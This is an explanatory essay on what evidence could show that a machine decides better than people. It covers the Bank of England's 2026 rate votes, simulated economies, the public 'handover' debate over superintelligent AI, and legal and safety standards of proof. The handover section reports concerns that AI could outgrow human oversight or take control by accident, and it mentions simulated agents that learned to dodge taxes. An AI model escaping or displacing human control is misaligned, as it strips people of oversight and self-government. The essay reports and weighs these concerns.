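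On 4 February 2026 the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee voted 5–4 to keep the Bank's main interest rate at 3.75 per cent rather than cut it to 3.5 per cent. A higher rate makes borrowing more expensive, so people spend less and prices rise more slowly, but some people may lose their jobs. The government has given the Committee a target of 2 per cent inflation and asks it to support growth and employment. Inflation in December had been 3.4 per cent. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary, February 2026* (2026) gives each member's reasons.

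A bail study can compare a strict judge with a lenient one who saw similar defendants. But Britain has only one economy, so nobody knows what would have happened to prices and jobs if interest rates had been 3.5 per cent, or whether a machine would have voted better. Other central banks chose different rates, but their economies had different problems.

The Committee also makes too few decisions to average out the other influences on inflation. Suppose a quarter-point cut raises inflation two years later by 0.1 percentage points, and those other influences have a combined standard deviation of 1.5 points. Even if the Committee chose between cutting and holding by tossing a coin, it would need about 5,600 decisions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the cut's effect with 95 per cent confidence. At eight meetings a year, that would take 700 years.

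The results also arrive late. Some Bank of England policymakers warned in February that changes in the structure of the economy always take a long time to show up in the data, and by then something else has usually happened. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, wrote that no big new shocks were hitting monetary policy. The Business Times' *Bank of England holds rates after narrow 5-4 vote, signals reduction ahead* reports that the Bank's staff expected inflation to dip to 1.7 per cent and then stay near 2. Conflict in the Middle East then pushed up energy prices. By the spring the Bank was publishing three scenarios, which ActionForex's *BoE Holds at 3.75% as Pill Dissent for Hike* sets out.

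| When the Bank published it | Inflation expected in mid-2027 |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | about 2% |
| Spring 2026, three scenarios | 2.9%, 3.2% or 5.6% |
| November 2026 | about 5% |

The November figure comes from Financial News' *Bank of England lifts Bank Rate to 4%* (2026). That month eight members voted to raise the rate to 4 per cent and the ninth, Catherine Mann, wanted 4.25. It was the first rise since 2023 (Popowicz, *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023*, 2026). Scoring the votes of the five who refused to cut in February by what inflation did later would mostly measure luck. They did not refuse because they foresaw the energy shock, and the Committee could have reversed a cut within months.

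Even a full record of what would have happened at each rate would not show who voted well, because the members disagreed about which mistake was worse. Megan Greene, who voted to hold, thought it would be worse to cut and find that inflation persisted. Swati Dhingra, who voted to cut, thought it would be much worse to hold while demand weakened. Suppose the loss from the first mistake is 1 and the loss from the second is w, with a 40 per cent chance that inflation persists and a 60 per cent chance that demand weakens. The expected loss is then 0.4 from cutting and 0.6w from holding. Someone who sets w at 0.5 should hold and someone who sets it at 2 should cut, even if they agree on every fact. The members also disagreed about the facts. Sarah Breeden took a staff study as evidence that wage bargaining had not changed much, while Huw Pill read the same study and still thought that it had.

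Finally, the public reacts to the decision and to how the Committee made it. Much of the argument in February was about whether households and firms would expect lower inflation once they saw it fall, since those expectations affect wages and prices. Clare Lombardelli worried that having to reverse a cut would damage the Bank's credibility. The close vote also gave investors a reason to bet on an earlier cut, and such bets influence mortgage rates. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns in data collected under one policy may not hold when the policy changes. Records of how people behaved while a committee set interest rates may therefore be a poor guide to how they would behave if they knew a machine set them.

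Laws and wars raise the same difficulties. New York's new bail law took effect in January 2020, two months before the pandemic closed much of the state, so a comparison of crime before and after the law mixes its effects with the pandemic's. Legislators can sometimes avoid this problem by introducing a law in some districts first, but nobody can do that with a war. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even, and the crisis ended peacefully. If we had thought it equally likely that his policy carried a one-in-three or a one-in-twenty risk of war, learning that peace held would raise the probability of the lower risk only from 50 to 59 per cent.

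### Simulated economies

As a substitute for evidence about a real economy, researchers can build an artificial one and run it thousands of times. The AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce published in its final form in 2022, was a small simulated world whose workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for money. The workers, some more skilled than others, learned by trial and error how to earn more, while another program learned how to tax them. That program's score was total income multiplied by a measure of equality that runs from 0 to 1, so an economy with an income of 100 and equality of 0.5 scores 50, and a poorer but more equal one with 80 and 0.65 scores 52. In the project's first report, from 2020, the learned taxes scored 16 per cent better than taxes set by a well-known formula from economic theory. The workers also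 learned to pay less tax by alternating between high and low incomes, which nobody had programmed them to do.

DeepMind's "Democratic AI", by Raphael Koster and colleagues (2022), used real people for the final test. Four players started with unequal sums and chose how much to put into a common fund, which grew and was then divided among them under some rule. Researchers trained an AI system on simulated players that imitated recorded human play, and it designed a rule to win votes. The rule rewarded people for the share of their own money that they put in. Real players tried this rule and a rival, such as dividing the fund equally or in proportion to the amount each player contributed, and most voted for the AI's rule.

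Later researchers have made the simulated people more lifelike. In the *LLM Economist* (2025), by Seth Karten and colleagues, language models play workers whose incomes and backgrounds match American census data, and another language model sets their taxes. But the simulation still doesn't measure how real workers would respond to a tax.

Such results support a claim about governing only if two assumptions hold. The first is that real people would respond to a new policy roughly as the simulated ones do, though real people may find loopholes that the simulation does not contain. The second is that the score reflects what the public wants. Multiplying income by equality is one of many possible weightings, and a majority can vote for a rule that exploits the minority.

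The earlier bound on the loss from a wrong model applies here too, so the rule that is best in the model can be worse than the one that is best in reality by up to twice the model's error. The Bank's inflation scenarios for mid-2027 were 2.7 points apart, while the illustrative effect of a quarter-point cut was 0.1 points. This comparison is a little harsh, since a model can be wrong about the level of inflation and still be right about the difference a cut would make, but nobody can observe that difference.

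### Forecasts and smaller decisions

Forecasts are easier to check than decisions. A machine could publish its predictions for years alongside the Bank's, and the public could score both, as ForecastBench does with other events. Alan Taylor, who voted to cut interest rates in February, used the Bank's own forecasts as evidence. Over the previous year its staff had repeatedly lowered their inflation forecasts, even though they were also assuming lower interest rates. Taylor argued that the forecasts should have risen if inflation was as stubborn as some colleagues feared. The revisions were evidence against that view of the economy, and using them did not require repeating the year under a different policy.

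Inferring that a good forecaster would govern well requires assuming that whoever best predicts events under the present policy also knows what a different policy would do. A barometer forecasts rain well, but moving its needle doesn't stop the rain. A useful forecast can also look wrong because people acted on it. If a machine warned of 5 per cent inflation, and the Committee raised rates in response and kept inflation to 3 per cent, the warning would count as a two-point error.

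The machine could instead publish a forecast for each option before every vote, and the public could later score the forecast for the option the Committee chose. Close votes would be the most informative, because a 5–4 decision could easily have gone the other way and so is closer to a random choice. This would still take decades, but it would at least test whether the machine knows what each option would lead to.

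The third substitute is success at smaller decisions. Governments already rely on it when they choose people, since a central bank governor has usually run something less important first. Relying on it for a machine assumes that large decisions require the same abilities as small ones. Waymo's record on city streets did not carry over to freeways, and going from assessing benefit claims to running an economy is a much bigger step. It also assumes that other people will behave as before. Few people would study a program that allocates parking permits, but banks and foreign governments would spend heavily to find out how to manipulate one that set interest rates.

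### Who could recognise a better judgement?

There is also a philosophical objection to any proof that a machine judges better than people. The proof would have to rely on human judgement, because no other judgement is available. *Golem.AI* compares this to the "experimenter's regress", which the sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch described in 1993. Scientists may be able to tell that a new instrument works only by checking that it gives the right result, when they can learn the right result only from an instrument that works.

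The regress comes in two versions. In the first, developers train a system on past human decisions and test whether it predicts them. A program that had learned the Committee's habits might have forecast the 5–4 split exactly, but that would show only that it reproduces the Committee's decisions, including the mistakes. In the second, developers want the system to decide better than people, so they can no longer treat disagreement with people as an error, and they have nothing else to check the system against. They might use the most careful human deliberation as the standard, but then they are imitating people again and have to assume without proof that careful people decide better than hasty ones.

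The usual reply is that people can often recognise results they could not have produced. A beginner can see who won a chess game between grandmasters. Mathematicians can check a proof they could not have found. A patient can tell that a treatment worked without knowing any medicine.

This reply defeats the regress as a general argument, but it works only where the result is visible and people agree in advance on what counts as success. The February vote meets neither condition. People can recognise gross failures in government, such as famine, ruinous inflation or a lost war, so they would notice if a machine governed disastrously, but they might not notice for centuries if it governed slightly worse than the people it replaced.

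*Golem.AI* proposes public argument and agreement as a solution. This is a reasonable way to choose aims, but it is less reliable for matters of fact, because people can agree on something false, and a persuasive machine could win their agreement without making better decisions.

### The handover dispute of 2026

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever hand the power to govern to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. The news site Axios reported on 25 November that many people at the AI company Anthropic thought humanity should hand over some decisions to such systems. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called this a "silent consensus" in AI safety circles, according to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*.

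The blogger Scott Alexander has made the fullest case for "handoverism". He rejects the separate view that AI should replace people or override their interests. He holds a liberal view of government, in which the state exists to provide services such as public order and redistribution and has no special dignity that requires a human to run it. He argues that we would let robots collect rubbish if they did it better than people, and he sees no reason in principle to treat legislators or presidents differently.

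Alexander first proposes building military AI that is loyal to democracy itself and to no person or group. A would-be dictator today needs soldiers and workers to cooperate, and many would refuse. Once machines do both jobs, whoever commands them could seize power permanently. Requiring several officials to approve each order would not solve this, because they could conspire. His second proposal is to let an AI stand for president. He imagines a candidate that cannot lie, wants nothing for itself and is wiser than its human rivals, and asks why anyone would vote against it. In his third proposal, each citizen trains an AI representative to vote as they would with more time and information, and can overrule it.

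Alexander admits that all this is speculative. The presidential example assumes that the machine is better, so it tests whether we would object to a superior ruler for being a machine. Many people would object little or not at all. But real voters would have to judge whether the machine was better from campaign claims, test scores and its conduct in lesser jobs. The argument about soldiers is stronger, because it compares the machine with a tyrant instead of a good government. It still needs proof of loyalty, and a hidden flaw would be present in every copy of the same soldier.

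Opponents of a handover give two kinds of reason. One is that people could not keep such systems safe. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs on 30 November that humans must always retain control over AI. According to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he said the UK AI Security Institute had advised that it believes, but is not certain, that AI's abilities could grow beyond people's capacity to oversee it. Burnham wants other countries to agree that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers must report risks and incidents, and that independent experts must be able to check their work.

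The other reason is that people should run their own affairs even if a machine would do it better. Burnham also said that elected governments must shape AI's future, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that curing cancer in exchange for losing "all agency and control and voice in the future" is a terrible sales pitch, The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports. Better test results might answer the first kind of reason, but they have no bearing on this one.

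Altman also thinks the need for human control should limit how fast AI advances, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, he adds that control could pass to machines by accident as well as by design, and that competition between companies makes this more likely. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". In a reply quoted by Common Dreams, the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so. In *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi similarly argues that the companies' leaders have no stable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent machines, and that every alternative except not building them is at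 least as bad.

Keeping humans in charge also doesn't settle which humans should be in charge. President Donald Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. That is also human control, but it puts the power in the presidency, the office that Alexander's argument about soldiers gives the most reason to worry about.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that he favours handing governance to AI. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it decides better or faster than democracy. He doubts this, but argues that even if it were true, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He thinks the argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". He distinguishes this from letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He expects automation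 of such tasks to save many lives, but wants limits where AI builds its own successors or puts too many people out of work. The Straits Times notes that in February he had told *The New York Times* that he wanted AI to take over where lives or safety are at stake, which is consistent with the distinction if he meant tasks of this kind.

The distinction is sound for cars, but much public business falls in between. Setting interest rates looks like a task, since elected ministers choose the target and unelected experts try to hit it. A machine could replace the experts without a constitutional change. But it would then have to decide, as Greene and Dhingra did, whether lingering inflation is worse than lost jobs, which is a political question. Ministers could answer it themselves by setting the value of w in the machine's instructions, though they would first have to agree on a number and defend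 it in public. If they did not, people could lose control of much of government through a series of decisions that each looked technical.

### Knowing better and having authority

The philosopher David Estlund makes a more careful version of Amodei's remark about autocracy in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He breaks the case for rule by the wise into three claims: that some political decisions are better than others, that some people know more than others about which ones are better, and that those people should therefore rule. Estlund accepts the first two but denies that the third follows, asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Authority is the power to give others a duty to obey, and being right does not confer that power. A neighbour who knows more about nutrition than you do may give excellent advice, but has no right to decide what you eat.

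Estlund argues that although somebody has to make political decisions for everyone, a justification for ruling people must be one that every reasonable point of view among them could accept. Reasonable people disagree about who is wise, and an expert's training may come with biases that nobody has detected. Estlund thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to decide better than chance, and partly because people can accept it without agreeing on whose judgement is superior. A machine with excellent results in medicine and driving would face the same objection, since people could reasonably doubt that those results extend to war or taxation.

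Instrumentalists reply that good results can justify authority. The philosopher Richard Arneson, in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), argues that nobody has a basic right to a share of power over other people, so we should choose whichever system best protects everyone's rights and interests over time. People who suffer under a bad policy gain little from knowing that a majority chose it. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), argues that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its instructions than by relying on their own judgement. Collision warnings in an airliner's cockpit meet this standard, because crews who obey them are less likely to crash. Raz adds that on some matters deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, and many people would include choosing a government among them.

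If the instrumentalists are right, a machine's claim to govern depends entirely on evidence that it would govern better, and nobody has that evidence for decisions like the February vote. Instrumentalists would find the Committee almost as hard to defend, because nobody has measured its expected loss either. But Parliament can change the Committee's target and replace its members, and voters can replace the government. If people hand power to a machine because they mistakenly trust its judgement, they need to be able to take that power back. Alexander's AI president would face an election after four years, and his citizens could overrule their AI representatives at any time, but an army of machines would be much harder to dismiss.

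## Standards of proof in law and safety regulation

Giving a machine power might be hard to reverse, which is a reason to want stronger evidence first. Courts and regulators often face smaller versions of this problem and must decide how much doubt to tolerate.

### A threshold from the costs of error

Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that a machine is better than the people it would replace. Let A be the loss from adopting a machine that is in fact worse, and B the loss from rejecting one that is in fact better. Adopting then has an expected loss of (1 − p) × A, and rejecting has an expected loss of p × B. Adopting is the better choice when

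(1 − p) × A < p × B, which rearranges to p > A/(A + B)

If wrongly adopting a machine is nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting one, an agency should adopt it only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that the machine is better. If the two mistakes are equally bad, anything above 50 per cent is enough. The staff of a remote clinic with no doctor might think rejecting a good diagnostic program is three times as bad as accepting a poor one, and their threshold would then be 25 per cent.

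The legal scholar John Kaplan applied this reasoning to trials in 1968. A juror who is 80 per cent sure of the truth needs to know whether that is enough. This holds even if jurors should aim at the truth and not at good consequences, an objection raised in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*. The main legal standards differ on whether 80 per cent is enough.

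| Standard of proof | Typical use | Common reading | Implied ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of probabilities | Most civil claims | Above 50% | 1 to 1 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | American civil cases with a lot at stake | About 75% | 3 to 1 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal convictions | 90% or more | At least 9 to 1 |

Only the first figure is firm, because courts generally decline to put numbers on the other two. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court described a standard of proof as a way to allocate the risk of error between the two sides. The case concerned a man whose mother had asked a court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. Texas's highest court had accepted the balance of probabilities, but the U.S. Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence because the patient's liberty was at stake. It did not require proof beyond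 reasonable doubt, partly because psychiatrists might never be that certain that someone is dangerous. Similarly, anyone who demands proof beyond reasonable doubt that a machine would set interest rates better is in effect refusing to use one, since no available evidence could meet that standard.

The threshold for conviction doesn't fix how many mistakes of each kind will happen. Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer suggests convicting only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or 91 per cent. Suppose the evidence makes 800 of 1,000 defendants 95 per cent likely to be guilty and the other 200 only 50 per cent likely. Jurors who use that threshold convict 40 innocent people and acquit 100 guilty ones, or 2.5 wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. If the 200 were only 10 per cent likely to be guilty, the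 jurors would acquit just 20 guilty people, fewer than the 40 innocent people they convict.

An agency also can't read p directly off a statistical test. Suppose developers submit 1,000 systems, of which 100 are better than the present staff, and the test has an 80 per cent chance of passing a better system and at most a 5 per cent chance of passing any other. It would pass 80 of the better systems and up to 45 of the others, so the probability that a passing system is better could be as low as 80/125, or 64 per cent. If half the systems submitted were better, that probability would be at least 94 per cent.

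The threshold for approval affects which systems developers submit. Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar at Harvard, points out that proof burdens also apply to product launches and medical treatment, and he stresses their effect on how people behave beforehand. If approval is easy to get, companies will submit more barely tested systems, and a pass will be weaker evidence of a system's quality.

The loss from a wrong adoption is smaller if the agency can reverse the decision. Suppose that permanently adopting a bad system would cause a loss of 9, but the agency would notice the problem and remove the system after a tenth of the time. A falls to 0.9 and the threshold falls to 0.9/1.9, or 47 per cent. This is a strong argument for trial periods, but only where somebody measures the results.

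### Seven working standards

Safety rules rarely state the threshold for proof as a probability. Most set a benchmark for the machine and leave reviewers to decide how sure they need to be that the machine has met it.

| Rule | Key wording | Compared with | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German ethics commission on automated driving | "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving" | Human driving in general | Advice to government from 2017, not law |
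| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers" | Careful, competent drivers | Passed, but the safety principles are still a draft |
| UN regulation on automated driving | "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver" | Careful, competent drivers | Open to objections until the end of January 2027 |
| EU approval of fully automated vehicles | No risk "increased compared to a manually driven vehicle" | Human driving in comparable services | In force, amended since 2022 |
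| Airliner systems | Catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable" | No human benchmark | In force |
| US medical-device clearance | "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale | Another device | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Remaining risk "judged to be acceptable" | No human benchmark | Duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |

Only the German commission required automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers before they could be licensed, a condition it called a "positive balance of risks". The British Act also aims for automated vehicles to make the roads safer overall, but it requires each vehicle only to match its human benchmark. The UN and EU driving rules require the machine to be no worse than their benchmark, as in a non-inferiority trial. The other three contain no comparison with people.

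Whether a machine makes better decisions than people depends partly on which people it is compared with. British law already judges human drivers against a "careful and competent" standard, according to *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. This standard excludes drunk or distracted drivers, so a machine that only equals it should be safer than the average driver. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out ten draft principles for applying the standard to automated vehicles, one of which is that these vehicles should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) gives 9 September as the end of the consultation and expects the principles to go to Parliament in 2027.

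Some respondents wanted a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department declined because British trials are too small to show a statistically significant difference, police collision records are unreliable in some areas, and crash figures are available only after the decision to authorise a vehicle. It proposes instead to test how a car behaves, including whether it anticipates hazards, obeys traffic law and adapts to the weather. British officials have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for lane-keeping systems, modelled on a driver good enough to enter training as an examiner.

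The weakest step in the department's reasoning is its expectation that cars which behave like careful drivers will, as a group, be as safe as careful drivers. A learner who passes the driving test also knows many things the examiner never checks, such as that a child may follow a ball into the road, but a machine might pass without being able to account for them. The Act requires the government to report every year on how the cars have performed, which will at least test the assumption.

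The UN regulation sets the same benchmark, though its status is less settled than early reports suggested. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that it would enter into force in about a month. But a United Nations (2026) treaty notice dated 30 July gives the participating countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a parallel text for countries including the United States, China and Canada is a non-binding template. Manufacturers can partly choose how to show that they meet the benchmark. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes a British proposal under which each company would explain its own method, so two companies could meet the same standard with different tests,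 such as a comparison with a model driver or an assessment of behaviour.

A footnote to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative limit for putting a system on the market. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about a third of the American death rate that RAND used. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it meets this limit, a fleet would need to run for about 30 million hours without a death, which would take 1,000 cars running 12 hours a day nearly seven years. No company could do that before launch, so most of the evidence has to come from elsewhere. The regulation also lets manufacturers propose another measure.

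Aviation's figure of one in a billion flight hours came from accident records. Regulators observed that serious accidents had happened about once in a million hours, and that failures of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one in 10 million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided that rate equally among them, which gives one in a billion hours for each. Nobody can test software to that level, so regulators require developers to follow a strict process for writing, reviewing and testing the code, and don't ask for a failure probability.

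American regulators clear most medical devices that need their review by comparing them with a device already on sale. A new program for reading scans can therefore reach hospitals without anyone showing that it reads them better than a radiologist. A new type of device with no equivalent needs evidence that gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. A system that checks people with diabetes for eye damage took that route. In a test on 900 people, it met its targets of detecting at least 85 per cent of those with the disease and clearing at least 82.5 per cent of those without. Later systems can claim equivalence to it, so targets chosen early can influence approvals for many years.

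The EU's AI Act covers systems it classes as high-risk, including software that assesses benefit claims or the risk that someone will reoffend. *Article 9*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to reduce risks until what remains is "judged to be acceptable". Other articles require suitable data, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. A system could meet all these duties and still make worse decisions than the officials it replaced. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties, partly because the technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

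### What a safety case contains

Few companies can prove safety by counting accidents, so the UN regulation relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the new rules give more weight to the safety case, on-road monitoring and audits of the company's safety management than to pass-or-fail tests.

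Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in one town. Its main claim is that the taxis are at least as safe as careful and competent drivers on the town's mapped streets, in dry weather and below 40 miles an hour. It divides this into smaller claims, for example that a taxi detects pedestrians in time to stop, never leaves the mapped streets and gets correct answers from its remote staff. The argument explains why the smaller claims together establish the main one. The evidence for each smaller claim might include simulations, track tests and miles driven with a safety driver on board.

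Small doubts about individual claims add up. If the argument needs five smaller claims and each has a 2 per cent chance of being false, the chance that all five are true could be as low as 90 per cent. The company may also have overlooked another claim that the argument needs.

Engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt part of a safety case. A defeater may contradict a claim directly. For example, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not cleared to use, a counterexample to any claim that the cars stay within their operating domain. A defeater may instead discredit the evidence, as when the pedestrians in a simulator never step out from behind a parked van. Or it may show that sound evidence doesn't support the claim, for example because the company ran every test before the latest software update.

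A reviewer has to look for defeaters because the company has an incentive to look for support. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that it was full of errors and had missed the dangers that caused the fire. The people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

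### Whether machines should face a higher standard

Coglianese and Lai argue that officials should compare a machine with how people really perform. People get tired, forget things and have prejudices, and committees fall into groupthink, so a machine need not be perfect to be an improvement. They still want officials to adopt a digital system only if it would demonstrably improve on current practice. Most of the rules in the table above are less demanding than this test.

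In the RAND report *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared releasing driverless cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. They tested a wide range of assumptions about how quickly the cars would spread and improve. Early release saved more lives over about 15 years in nearly all of these scenarios, and over about 30 years in all of them. In many, it saved more than half a million additional American lives over the long run. This is partly because experience from cars on the road helps make later versions safer.

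The estimate assumes that the cars really are 10 per cent safer when they are released. By the formula in Kalra's earlier report with Paddock, showing this from deaths would take about 51 billion miles of driving, or some 245 years at Waymo's present pace. Anyone who follows the early-release policy must therefore act on much weaker evidence. That can still be reasonable. If cars 10 per cent more dangerous would cause as many extra deaths as cars 10 per cent safer would prevent, then A equals B and the threshold is 50 per cent.

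Those who want a higher standard argue that A is larger than B. One of their reasons is that a machine's errors are correlated, because a single fault can affect a whole fleet, as Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues note in *Science of Safe AI* (2025). Suppose each of 100 judges has a 1 per cent chance a year of developing a serious, persistent error, and so does a program that could replace them all. On average one court in 100 is affected either way, but the program has a 1 per cent chance of affecting every court at once, while independent judges have practically none. This matters if the harm grows faster than the number of courts affected, for instance because the jails overflow or no unaffected court is left for comparison. However, engineers can correct a shared error everywhere with one update, which nobody can do for judges.

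Critics also say that nobody answers for a machine's mistakes. That is a good reason to withhold approval until somebody does, and legislators can assign that responsibility. Under the British scheme, each authorised vehicle has a regulated body responsible for keeping it up to standard, and the government can penalise that body. The third reason is that replacing people can be hard to reverse. An agency that dismisses its caseworkers may have nobody left who can do the job when the software fails. This risk raises A a great deal for a full replacement but hardly at all for a trial in one office.

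Responses to the British consultations were also divided. Some people thought "careful and competent" too low a standard for a machine, while companies replied that nobody had defined a higher one or could measure it. A survey by the consultancy DG Cities, which the Department for Transport cites, found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support.

Part of this dispute comes from confusing how well a machine must perform with how much evidence we need that it does. A British learner gets a licence after about 40 minutes with an examiner, because we know from millions of others how people who pass that test tend to drive. We know much less about how a new machine's test results relate to its driving, so it is fair to require far more evidence for the machine, even if both must meet the same standard of driving. The case for also requiring the machine to drive better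 is weaker, and depends mostly on how much harm would result if many machines failed together.

### A risk score at sentencing

American courts have allowed risk scores under much weaker standards. In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him high-risk, and the judge mentioned them when sending him to prison for six years. Loomis appealed, arguing that the formula was a trade secret, that the score described groups of offenders rather than him, and that it took his sex into account.

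In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence of Eric Loomis, whose judge had seen his score from COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The court ruled that judges may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. A presentence report that includes the score must warn judges that the formula is secret, that the scores are based on group data, that the tool had not been validated on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had questioned its treatment of minority offenders. Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account, but the court held that he had to prove the judge had relied on his sex in sentencing him, and that he had failed to do so.

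Nobody had to show that COMPAS predicts better than judges do, or that judges sentence better when they have it. The court could defend this by saying that the score was only one consideration among several, so a bad score would do limited harm. But the harm depends on how much judges rely on the score, which the court did not measure. A judge who is told only that a score may be unreliable can't know how much to discount it.

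### Burden, checking and expiry

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who carries the burden of proof. The Dane County trial, for example, left it unclear over a wide range of weights whether the judge or the bail tool decides better alone. That result keeps the tool from replacing the judge if its supporters carry the burden, but the tool could replace the judge if its opponents carry it. Wang and colleagues would put the burden on developers, while in Wisconsin much of it fell on the defendant.

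European and UN driving rules require the manufacturer to present its case for a vehicle's safety before selling it. Inside Global Tech reports that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force in the United States in May 2026. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, although some states require permits first, and a regulator must show a defect to force a recall.

The party with the burden of proof usually also produces the data, so someone else needs to check it. UN News reports that manufacturers must submit to audits of their safety management, keep records in the vehicle for regulators to inspect, and report on performance after launch. The AI Act has weaker checks for most public decisions. According to the text reproduced by SpringLex (2024), providers of high-risk systems in every listed area except biometrics assess their own compliance, so a company that sells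 a benefits program to a ministry also certifies it.

Approvals also go out of date as software and conditions change. Under the European Commission's *Article 44*, certificates from outside assessors last at most five years for AI in regulated products and four for other high-risk uses. But a provider that assesses itself has no certificate to renew and must repeat the assessment only if it substantially changes the system. American device clearances don't expire, but the manufacturer needs a new one for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the regulator has already approved a plan for such changes. Britain's government can suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation at any time, which suits software that changes every few weeks better than a fixed term.

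Systems already in use often get more time to comply. In the EU, a high-risk system that is on the market before the new duties begin is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.
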